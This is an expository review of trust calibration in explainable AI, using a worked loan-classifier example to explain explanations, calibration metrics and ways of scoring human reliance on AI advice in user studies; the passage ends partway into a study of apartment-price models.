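# Trust calibration in explainable AI: from classifiers to open-ended generative systems

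## Classifiers, explanations and calibrated trust

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that looks for ways to show people why a machine-learning model produced a given output. It developed mostly around classifiers, models that assign each input one label from a fixed list, such as "malignant" or "benign" for a tumour, or "repay" or "default" for a borrower. Many classifiers are too complicated for anyone to read directly, yet doctors, lenders and judges use their outputs in decisions where mistakes have serious consequences. Researchers hoped explanations would help these people tell good outputs from bad ones. The goal is trust calibration, meaning that a person's trust should match what the system can do, overall and ideally case by case.

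### A loan classifier with two features

An invented bank will do for the basic terms. Its classifier takes two features (measured properties of the input), yearly income and existing debt, and labels each applicant "repay" or "default". With all amounts in thousands of pounds, it computes a margin

$$m = \text{income} - 1.5 \times \text{debt} - 30$$

and outputs "repay" when $m$ is zero or more. On a chart with debt along the bottom and income up the side, $m = 0$ is a straight line. That line is the decision boundary, which divides the inputs that get one label from the inputs that get the other.

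Most classifiers also report a confidence score, the model's estimate of the probability that its output is correct. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) defines it as the model's predicted probability for the most likely label, so with two labels it ranges from 50% to 100%. Suppose the bank's classifier estimates the probability of repayment as $1/(1+e^{-m/5})$, a common S-shaped curve. An applicant exactly on the line gets a confidence score of 50%, and the score rises with distance from the line on either side.

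The remaining element is the ground truth, the correct answer against which an output is judged. Suppose people in this town repay whenever their income is at least 30 plus their debt. The classifier then gives debt too much weight, 1.5 instead of the true 1.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Margin | Label | Confidence | What the applicant would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 10 | −15 | default | 95% | default |
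| Ben | 42 | 10 | −3 | default | 65% | repay |
| Carla | 75 | 40 | −15 | default | 95% | repay |
| Dev | 60 | 10 | +15 | repay | 95% | repay |

The classifier is wrong about Ben, Carla and everyone else who falls between its own line and the true one, a wedge that widens as debt grows. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng et al., 2022) draws the same kind of picture, with the model's errors filling the area between two lines. The edge of that area is the error boundary, which divides the inputs the model gets right from those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi et al., 2019) warns readers not to confuse it with the decision boundary, where the model's label changes. In the bank's case, one side of the wedge runs along the decision boundary, but the other side is the true line, which is not part of the classifier. The confidence score can't be used to locate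 the error boundary either, since Ana and Carla get the same label with the same 95% confidence and only Ana's label is correct.

People can learn an AI's error boundary without learning the task. Bansal and colleagues built a game in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid jobs, judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI system called Marvin. The researchers generated the decision boundary at random, so workers could not learn to spot defects themselves. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents and accepting bad advice cost 16. Workers could also press a "compute" button, which gave the right answer but earned nothing. To score well, they had to learn where Marvin failed (on small circles, for example) and press the button there. Over the rounds, workers came closer to the best possible policy, and they scored higher when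 one combination of features marked the errors than when two did. These results probably overstate people's ability somewhat, since the researchers dropped the worst-performing quarter of workers to remove spam. Real error boundaries are also blurrier. A doctor may have different information about a patient than a model does, which can make the model's failures look random to the doctor.

### Explaining one refusal

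Ana asks why the bank turned her down. A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. If the average applicant earns 40 and owes 4, that applicant's margin is +4. Ana's lower income subtracts 10 and her higher debt subtracts another 9, giving her a margin of −15. A chart would show these two contributions as bars of nearly equal length, both pointing towards "default". Zhang and colleagues gave people a chart like this for a classifier that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, with a bar for each of eight attributes such as occupation and marital status.

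The bank's formula is simple enough that anyone can read the contributions off it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, an algorithm for explaining models that are too complex to read this way. LIME treats the classifier as a closed box. It makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and runs the classifier on each. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and the weights in that sum are the explanation. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts flu, with "sneeze" and "headache" counting for the prediction and "no fatigue" counting against it.

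An example-based explanation consists of comparable cases. According to *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024), a survey of user studies, these are usually the nearest cases in the training data with the same label. Ana might see three past borrowers with incomes of 29, 31 and 32 and debts of 11, 9 and 12, all of whom defaulted.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan because their income was £30,000 and would have got it at £45,000. By the bank's numbers, Ana's margin also reaches zero at an income of £45,000, or if she keeps her current income and pays off her whole £10,000 debt. Wachter and colleagues treat the smallest sufficient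 change, the "closest possible world", as the ideal, but they admit that people can measure closeness in different ways and that several counterfactuals will often help more than one. Ana, for example, may be able to clear her debt but have no prospect of a raise. Wachter and colleagues were concerned with people subject to automated decisions, who may want to contest a decision or do better next time.

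The loan officer cannot tell from any of this whether the classifier is right. Carla's attribution is +35 for income and −54 for debt. An officer who has seen many high earners repay large mortgages would find the −54 suspicious, but one without that experience would have nothing to compare it with. Chen and colleagues use a formal model to argue the general point. Because explanations mostly derive from the classifier's decision boundary, they argue, explanations can improve a person's understanding of that boundary, but can improve knowledge of the ground truth or of the classifier's errors only if the person has relevant intuitions about the task. If that is correct, a study that finds no benefit from explanations may have tested people who knew too little about the task to use them.

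All the explanations above are local: each concerns a single output. A global explanation describes the model's overall logic. For the bank, that could be the formula itself. For a model too complex to print, Ma lists substitutes such as a small decision tree that imitates it, a ranking of features by overall importance, or its accuracy. Ma classes confidence scores as local explanations, but grants that they do not directly explain why the model gave its answer. Local and global explanations agree when the decision boundary is straight, because a pound of debt then counts for the same amount everywhere, but they can differ when it is curved. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a feature can matter a great deal near one input and very little across the whole model, so a local explanation can be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model produced that output, and still mislead someone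 who generalizes from it.

### From more trust to calibrated trust

The standard vocabulary for the human side of trust calibration comes from research on autopilots and industrial control. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, the act of using what the system provides. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but use it anyway because the workload is too heavy.

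Lee and See describe calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust and a system's capabilities. Trust that exceeds those capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Their review gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground, and operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them. The review also defines resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust separates different levels of capability, so an officer whose trust hardly changes when the classifier's accuracy falls from 95% to 60% has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust follows particular parts of a system or particular situations. An officer might trust the bank's classifier the right amount on average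 and still refuse Carla, because that trust does not change when the debt column is large.

XAI research did not start with calibrated trust as its goal. Ribeiro and colleagues presented explanations as important for "getting humans to trust and use machine learning effectively". The same paper also gave a good reason to trust less. It used LIME to show that a text classifier with 94% accuracy on test data was distinguishing atheist from Christian posts by words such as "Posting" and "Host". But the broad assumption that explanations should raise trust spread through the field. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, found mixed evidence for this assumption and traced a move towards "appropriate" trust as the target. They also separated trust, which belongs to the person, from trustworthiness, which belongs to the system, because people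 often trust systems that do not deserve it.

Zhang and colleagues object to the older aim of increasing trust. They argue that displaying a model's high overall accuracy can make people accept more of its outputs but doesn't help them tell right outputs from wrong ones, and that raising trust in a poor model amounts to deception. Lee and See had already given designers the same advice in 2004: "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

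### A model's own calibration

Confusingly, machine-learning researchers use "calibration" for a property of models as well. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8: if the model is calibrated, about 80 of them should be right. To measure the shortfall, researchers sort $n$ outputs into bins $B_m$ by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps in proportion to bin size:

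$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The result is the expected calibration error. If the bank's classifier gives 200 applicants a score of 95% and is right about 170 of them, its accuracy in that bin is 85% and the gap is ten percentage points.

Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of their day were overconfident. A 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than a 5-layer design from the 1990s, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence and accuracy nearly matched. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some newer families of networks are both highly accurate and well calibrated, so higher accuracy does not always come with overconfidence.

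A person's trust can be well calibrated even if the model is not, and vice versa. An officer who has learned to discount the 95% for heavily indebted applicants has well-calibrated trust in a badly calibrated model. Conversely, officers might ignore the scores even after the bank has repaired them. Even a perfectly calibrated model can be useless for judging individual cases. A classifier that attaches 70% to every output and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores give the officer no way to tell Ana from Carla. Researchers studying trust therefore have to check the scores before showing them to anyone. Zhang and colleagues did this and found that their models' probabilities matched the outcomes very well.

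### How a language model produces text

A language model, the kind of generative system behind chatbots, writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. From the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers, and an early difference affects every later step. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens, and at 0 the software always takes the likeliest one. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that always maximizing likelihood works badly for open-ended writing, and proposed nucleus sampling, which draws only from the group of tokens that holds most of the probability. Even temperature 0 does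 not guarantee a repeatable answer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports that engineers ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because the number of requests a server handles together varies with traffic, which changes the order in which its chips add numbers and therefore how the results are rounded. Once the engineers removed that dependence, all 1,000 texts were identical, but ordinary users rarely have such control. Some models no longer accept a temperature setting at all, including Claude 5 Sonnet, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

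Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 papers with user studies of explanations. Every quantitative measure of behaviour they knew of concerned the true decision boundary, the model's decision boundary, or the model's errors, where the two differ. A generated essay or program does not fall on one side of a boundary, and the system may produce a different output on the next run. Can experiments based on those boundaries still show whether people's trust in such a system is calibrated?

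## How reliance on a classifier is scored

To score reliance, researchers need to know what a person would have decided without the classifier. Most use a procedure from psychology called the judge-advisor framework, in which the judge makes the decision and the advisor makes a recommendation that the judge can ignore. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recounts that psychologists first used the framework to study advice from other people, and that a wave of studies from around 2020 put an AI system, typically a classifier, in the advisor's place. In these studies, the participant answers alone, sees the classifier's label, and then gives a final answer.

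Unless people give an answer before they see the classifier's, a study can't tell whether the classifier influenced their final answer. A loan officer whose final label matches the classifier's may have changed their mind or may have already chosen that label. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) make this argument for asking twice, and most recent studies do. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and found that 20 had two or more steps.

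Asking people for an answer both before and after they see the AI's advice changes the task, though. People who have already committed to an answer may stick with it, and people who have already thought about a case are better prepared to question the advice. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this is partly why their own participants took so little advice. They suggest instead training a model on answers from people who worked without AI and using it to estimate what each participant would have answered first, although this is also only an approximation.

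### One officer, 100 applicants

Suppose the bank tests an officer on 100 past applicants whose outcomes it knows. The officer labels 70 correctly without help, and the classifier labels 80 correctly.

| At first | Cases | After seeing the advice, the officer | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | keeps the answer | 60 |
| Only the classifier right | 20 | switches in 15, holds firm in 5 | 15 |
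| Only the officer right | 10 | switches in 6, holds firm in 4 | 4 |
| Neither right | 10 | keeps the answer | 0 |

With only two labels, the officer and the classifier give the same answer whenever both are wrong, so they disagree in 30 cases. The officer's final accuracy is 79%. That is better than the officer did without the classifier, but the classifier alone would have got one more case right, and accuracy doesn't show how the officer reached the final answers.

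The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the AI's. Here it is 91%, because the officer agreed with the AI from the start in 70 cases and switched to its answer in 21. An officer who never looked at the advice would still score 70%, so a high agreement rate does not necessarily mean heavy reliance.

The switch fraction leaves out coincidental agreement by counting only initial disagreements. It is the share of these in which the person adopts the AI's answer, here 21 out of 30, or 70%. It does not measure whether the switches were good ones. Two other officers could also make 21 switches, and so have the same switch fraction and agreement rate as the first, but differ in accuracy. One who took all 20 pieces of good advice and one bad one would finish with 89% accuracy, while one who took all 10 pieces of bad advice and 11 good ones would finish with 71%.

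When the answer is a number, researchers can use the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves towards the recommendation:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}|}{|\text{advice} - \text{first answer}|}$$

(The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review swaps this fraction's numerator and denominator.) If the officer first puts an applicant's chance of default at 60%, the classifier puts it at 90%, and the officer settles on 80%, the weight is 20/30, or about 0.67. With two labels, the only possible values are 0 and 1, and their average over the 30 disagreements is 0.70, which equals the switch fraction. The measure is undefined when the first answer already equals the advice. Because it uses absolute values, it gives the same score to a person who moves toward the advice and a person who moves the same distance away from it. Like the switch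 fraction, it does not depend on whether the advice was right.

### Separate scores for taking and refusing advice

Researchers usually want to measure appropriate reliance, which means using good outputs and setting aside bad ones. Schemmer and colleagues score these two behaviors separately, and count only cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first and one of them was right. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the rate at which people took the AI's advice when it was right and they had started out wrong. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the rate at which people kept their own answer when it was right and the AI's advice was wrong.

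$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{15}{20} = 0.75 \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{4}{10} = 0.40$$

From these, Schemmer and colleagues derive a test for whether the person adds anything to the AI. The cases that the person rescues from bad advice have to outnumber the cases lost by refusing good advice. Write $N_P$ for the number of cases where only the person was right at first and $N_{AI}$ for the number where only the AI was:

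$$\text{RSR} \times N_P > (1 - \text{RAIR}) \times N_{AI}$$

For the officer that is 4 against 5, so the test fails, which is the one-point gap between 79% and 80%.

Neither ratio alone shows how well an officer can tell good advice from bad. An officer who switched in a random 70% of disagreements, without looking at the applications, would have an expected RAIR of 0.70 and an expected RSR of 0.30. At any rate of random switching, the two expected ratios add up to 1. The real officer's ratios add up to 1.15, so the officer has some of this ability, but not much, since random switching at the same rate would give 77% accuracy.

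The same check changes how to interpret Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. They had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a classifier. About half the participants also saw LIME highlights on the words that mattered most. Without highlights, the RAIR was 0.30 and the RSR 0.72. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. But the two ratios add up to about 1.01, which is what would result if people usually kept their first answer whether or not the advice was right. With highlights, the ratios were 0.39 and 0.69, which add up to 1.08, so that group did distinguish slightly between right and wrong advice. The rise in RAIR was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

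How often people take good advice and how often they stand by their own right answers can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included examples took more good advice than people with only feature-based explanations, but stood by their own right answers less often than people with no explanation. A pooled score can hide this, because when the AI is usually right, people can raise the score just by following it more. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised a combined appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against concluding that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

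The ratios leave out the 10 applicants that both the officer and the classifier got wrong, who account for nearly half of the officer's 21 final errors. The ratios can also rest on very few cases. One more refusal of bad advice would raise the officer's RSR from 0.40 to 0.50.

### An ideal decision-maker

The officer's results suggest both too little and too much reliance on the classifier. The officer scored below the classifier, so following every recommendation would have been better, which suggests too little reliance. But the officer made more mistakes by accepting bad advice (6) than by refusing good advice (5), which suggests too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that published studies run into this contradiction, which they attribute to judging each choice by its outcome. If advice has a 90% chance of being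 right, following it is sensible even if it turns out to be wrong.

They compare people instead with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, the person's own first answer and the AI's recommendation. The ideal decision-maker also knows how often the person and the AI are each right on each kind of case, and always picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. Payoffs can reflect the stakes, so that a bad loan costs more than refusing a good customer, but one point per correct label is enough here.

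The ideal score depends on how well the applications indicate who is right when the officer and the classifier disagree. Suppose the only useful clue is whether the applicant has a large debt. The debt is large in 12 of the 30 disagreements, and in those the officer is right 8 times and the classifier 4. In the other 18, the classifier is right 16 times and the officer twice. The best policy is for the officer to keep their own decision when the debt is large and switch to the classifier's otherwise, which gets 60 + 8 + 16 = 84 cases right. If the applications contained enough clues to settle every disagreement, the ideal score would be 90.

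Guo, Wu and colleagues then add an intermediate score, which is the best an ideal decision-maker could do if forced to switch exactly as often as the real person. The officer switched 21 times, so an ideal decision-maker with the debt clue would make 18 sensible switches plus 3 in large-debt cases, which loses one point on average.

| | One clue | Every disagreement settled |
|---|---|---|
| Always following the better of the two (the classifier) | 80 | 80 |
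| Ideal decision-maker | 84 | 90 |
| Ideal decision-maker who has to switch 21 times | 83 | 89 |
| The officer | 79 | 79 |

The drop from the ideal score to the intermediate one is the reliance loss, which comes from switching too often or too rarely. The drop from the intermediate score to the person's actual score is the discrimination loss, which comes from switching in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues divide both losses by the most that combining the person and the classifier could have gained, which is 4 points with the one clue. The officer's reliance loss is 1/4 and the discrimination loss is 4/4, so the officer switched about as often as they should have, but in the wrong cases. A warning to trust the classifier less would gain at most 1 point. A way to notice that the classifier's mistakes are concentrated among people with large debts would help more.

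RAIR and RSR each depend on both how readily a person switches and how well they choose, so neither ratio separates the two. They also don't estimate how much better anyone could have done with the same information.

That estimate is the hard part of the method. When the cases are texts, each one is unique, so no data set shows how often the AI is right on it. Guo, Wu and colleagues therefore calculate an upper bound, which treats every outcome as if the ideal decision-maker could have foreseen it, and a lower bound, which groups similar cases together. The two columns of the table differ in roughly this way. Their main results use the upper bound, but they report that the lower bound supports the same conclusions.

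They reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, from 2021, Bansal, Wu and colleagues had given people AI advice on multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test, and suspected that explanations had led to overreliance, meaning the use of outputs that people should have set aside. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another, a 2019 study by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, the classifier was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker could barely improve on always following it, so no explanation could have produced a much better result than the classifier alone.

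In the remaining experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, some participants predicted whether a defendant would be re-arrested before they saw the AI's recommendation, as in the judge-advisor procedure, and others saw the recommendation together with the question. Those who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking for a first answer may therefore improve the reliance that researchers are trying to measure.

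According to Guo, Wu and colleagues, an explanation doesn't help an ideal decision-maker, because it contains only information that was already in the case and the recommendation. Any benefit has to come from helping real people use that information. Their framework doesn't separate every cause of a bad choice. For example, a high discrimination loss could mean that people misjudge the AI or that they misjudge themselves.

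### Three meanings of overreliance

Researchers do not agree on which cases count as overreliance. Raees and Papangelis sorted their 22 studies into three views:

| View | Studies | What researchers compare | The officer's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 10 | the advice and the final answer | 16 cases of overreliance, 5 of underreliance |
| Appropriateness | 10 | first answer, advice and final answer, where the first two differ | 6 cases of overreliance, 5 of underreliance |
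| Dominance | 2 | the outcome with the AI's influence and without it | 15 answers improved, 6 made worse |

The traditional count is higher because it includes the 10 applicants that the officer and the classifier both got wrong. Schemmer and colleagues, who introduced the appropriateness view, object that the AI did not mislead anyone in those cases. That is a good objection if the question is how advice changes decisions. But if the officer's job is to catch the classifier's errors, leaving out these 10 uncaught errors makes the oversight look better than it was. The appropriateness view also requires an answer given before the advice, so researchers can't use it in studies that show the advice straight away.

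The dominance view comes from work by Cabitza and colleagues on whether technology leads people to better or worse decisions. Its labels can be confusing. In Raees and Papangelis's table, the officer's 15 good switches count as "appropriate reliance" on the traditional view but "beneficial over-reliance" on the dominance view.

Overreliance percentages vary with the definition even more than counts do. The officer accepted 16 of the 20 wrong recommendations, an overreliance rate of 80%. In the 10 of those cases where the officer started out right, the officer accepted 6 wrong recommendations, a rate of 60%. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides those same 6 cases by all 30 disagreements, which gives 20%. Anyone comparing overreliance rates from two studies has to check the denominators first.

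### Why a trust questionnaire is not enough

Asking people how far they trust the system is much simpler than measuring their behaviour, but it is a poor substitute, and studies that ask usually do both. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, participants rated statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. Average trust was 4.45 without highlights and 4.40 with them, even though the highlights group took noticeably more good advice. People with higher trust tended to take more good advice but also refused less bad advice, so higher trust was associated with more reliance but not with better reliance.

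People can also say they trust a classifier but not rely on it much. In *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026) asked 360 people to sort 20 mushrooms into edible and poisonous. For each mushroom, participants could decide for themselves or hand the decision to a classifier without seeing its label, and they lost points for mistakes. They handed over only 35% of the decisions, although they got 44.8% of their own wrong and the classifier got about 20% of its decisions wrong. Yet by the end, most of them reported a tendency to trust it.

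*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports the opposite mismatch. Participants rated one unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but followed its advice in 61% of the final trials. Where ratings and behaviour differed, the ratings generally tracked the quality of the advice more closely. People may notice that an advisor is bad and follow it anyway, which researchers would miss if they measured only ratings or only behaviour.

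The statistical link between trust and reliance is also unstable. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking study, stated trust explained about 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI. Higher trust went with more agreement across all participants. But it went with less agreement within each of the three groups the researchers analysed separately, although the link was not statistically significant in one of them. Visser and colleagues suggest that trust and distrust may be separate attitudes rather than two ends of one scale, though few studies have tested this. Someone can expect a classifier to help and still check everything it produces, and a single trust score would not capture that.

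### Conditions that the loan example meets

Researchers can score the officer's reliance this way because each label is either right or wrong, and the bank can find out which by looking up whether the applicant repaid. They can calculate agreement, switch fraction and weight of advice without knowing the right answers, but they need those answers to judge whether the reliance was appropriate. The accuracy figures, the two ratios and the ideal decision-maker also require them.

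The officer also makes only one decision per applicant, answering once before the advice and once after it, so a researcher can attribute a change of answer to the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the judge-advisor framework needs this separation between the person's contribution and the system's. Raees and Papangelis add that most studies score isolated interactions and rarely follow how reliance develops as people get used to a system.

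Finally, the officer has to accept or reject the classifier's label. Guo, Wu and colleagues concede that their framework does not suit tasks with a continuous answer, where people often settle on a figure that is neither their own nor the AI's. Weight of advice can score such answers, but only if there is a number to adjust. It could not score an officer who, like the classifier, counts an applicant's debts against them, but who rejects its label and offers a smaller loan.

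## Experiments that ask people to predict a classifier or find its faults

A study of reliance can show that an officer took bad advice without showing what the officer believed about the classifier. Other experiments test those beliefs more directly. Researchers show people some of a classifier's inputs and outputs, with or without explanations, and then ask what it will do next or what is wrong with it. For the bank's classifier, the questions might look like this:

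| Test | Question to the officer | Right answer | What the officer has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | An applicant earns 55 and owes 20. Which label will the classifier give? | "Default" | the decision boundary |
| Counterfactual simulation | Ana got "default". Which label would she get if she earned 50? | "Repay" | the decision boundary near Ana |
| Error detection | Carla got "default". Is that right? | No | the error boundary |
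| Fault finding | Is this classifier fit to use, and if not, why? | No, it counts debt too heavily | what the classifier relies on, and what it should rely on |

An officer who had memorized the bank's formula would answer both simulation questions correctly but could still be wrong about Carla. So a good score on one of these tests doesn't guarantee a good score on another, and only the error question comes close to measuring case-by-case trust calibration.

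### Simulation tests

In a simulation test, people predict what a model will output. In the version that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017, a person sees an input together with its explanation and names the output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, pointed out that this is often trivial because the explanation reveals the output. A LIME explanation, for example, includes a predicted probability. Hase and Bansal therefore showed people explanations for one set of cases and tested them on another.

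They also had to stop people from predicting the classifier's labels using only their knowledge of the task. If a classifier is right 80% of the time, a loan officer who can tell which applicants will repay can predict 80% of its labels without knowing anything about it. Hase and Bansal chose test cases so that the model was right on half of them, and always giving the true label would therefore score only 50%.

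Their most important addition was a control without explanations. People can learn a lot from bare examples: an officer who sees 16 applicants and their labels may well notice that the classifier refuses people with large debts. If researchers measure accuracy only after showing explanations, they will credit the explanations with that learning too. According to Hase and Bansal, no earlier simulation study had compared explained examples with the same examples unexplained. Their control was an earlier stage of the test for the same participants, rather than a separate group. The forward test went as follows:

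1. The participant studies 16 examples, each with the true label and the model's output.
2. Without looking back at them, the participant predicts the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. The participant studies the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. The participant predicts the outputs for the same new inputs again.

Any gain in accuracy between steps 2 and 4 counts as the effect of the explanations. In the counterfactual test, participants see an input, its true label, the model's output and an altered version of the input, and they predict the output for the altered version. They then predict it again with an explanation of the original output. Half of the alterations change the output, so always answering "same as before" scores 50%.

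The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They completed 39 tests and made 2,166 predictions about neural networks that labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, or personal records as showing an income above or below $50,000. Besides LIME, Hase and Bansal tried Anchor, which gives a rule, such as "the review contains this word", that makes the same output very likely; a prototype explanation, which shows a similar known case; a "decision boundary" explanation, which shows a series of edits that flips the output; and a combination of all four. Before they saw any explanations, participants predicted 63% of outputs correctly for the reviews and 71% for the records. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added, and it counts every prediction twice, once by type of data and once by type of test.

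| Explanation | Reviews | Records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Combination | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold are statistically significant. With 20 comparisons at the 5% level, about one would probably reach significance even if no explanation had any effect. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for LIME on the records runs from about 2 to 20 points, and most of the others are just as wide, so the study could have missed moderate benefits.

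In one of the failures, the model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's explanation was only the word "bittersweet". The altered sentence replaced that word with "teary" and changed two other words. Anchor's rule covers only sentences that contain "bittersweet", so participants could not tell from it that the output would become negative.

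Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted better with explanations they rated higher. The combined explanations got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve predictions. Ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing whether an explanation helps people predict outputs.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) objected that participants in this design always saw the unexplained examples first, so practice alone could raise their later scores. The criticism is fair, but scores on the forward test hardly rose, or even fell, with four of the five explanations. Researchers still use the counterfactual version. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) apply it to language models, with another language model in place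 of the participants.

### Heatmaps for image classifiers

Colin and colleagues gave each condition its own participants, 1,150 people in all. In each of three rounds, people saw five images with the classifier's labels and then predicted its labels for seven new images, without explanations. During training, some also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that mattered most to the output. Another group saw heatmaps of whatever stood out visually, which had nothing to do with the classifier. This group was there to check whether any heatmap would help simply by making people pay more attention. The researchers scored each method by its utility:

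$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training with explanations}}{\text{accuracy after training without them}}$$

The results depended heavily on the images. One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. People trained without heatmaps predicted about 62% of its labels, and people trained with Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, predicted about 82%, a utility of 1.34. On two families of leaves that laypeople can't easily tell apart, the best methods reached a utility of 1.13. On photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which the classifier had mislabelled, none of the six methods helped. The irrelevant heatmaps made no clear difference on any of the image sets, so attention doesn't explain the gains.

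Colin and colleagues think that heatmaps fail on the foxes because they show which regions of an image influenced the classifier but not which features of those regions mattered. If the ears are highlighted, a person still doesn't know whether their width or their pointedness mattered. In support, they found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, though this pattern rests on only three sets of images. They also found that the standard computed scores for faithfulness did not predict which heatmaps would help people.

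Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, showed people a photograph of a bird and four possible labels, each with its own heatmap but with the species names hidden. Participants picked the label they thought a classifier had chosen and the one they thought was correct. When the classifier was wrong, people with Grad-CAM heatmaps identified its choice 54% of the time but the correct label only 26% of the time. Chance was 25% for both, so the heatmaps helped people predict the classifier's output but gave them almost no help in identifying the bird.

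In another task, people saw one output at a time and judged whether it was correct. With Grad-CAM, they accepted 72% of the correct outputs and 67% of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to believe outputs even when they are wrong. But their study had no group without explanations, because the species names were hidden and such a group would have had no basis for judging. People may have accepted wrong outputs simply because they assume a classifier is usually right. The researchers also chose birds so that participants could not rely on their own knowledge. If Chen and colleagues are right that explanations reveal errors only to people with relevant intuitions about the task, an ornithologist might have done much better.

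HIVE also covered classifiers that compare parts of an image with stored patches from the training data. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE presented these patches differently from how the classifiers use them, for instance by hiding how strongly each one matched. This objection doesn't affect the Grad-CAM results. People also seem to value explanations that help them little. Across the HIVE studies, participants would choose a model without explanations over one with them only if it was 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, depending on the stakes.

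### A model that people could predict but not correct

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch more of a model's errors when they understand it better. The model estimated apartment prices in New York, so its output was an amount rather than a label. Participants guessed the model's estimate, saw it, and then gave their own. Some saw a model that used two features, bathrooms and floor area, and others saw one that used eight. Half of each group could see the model's weights. The researchers built the two models to give matching estimates for nearly all the apartments, so only the presentation differed.

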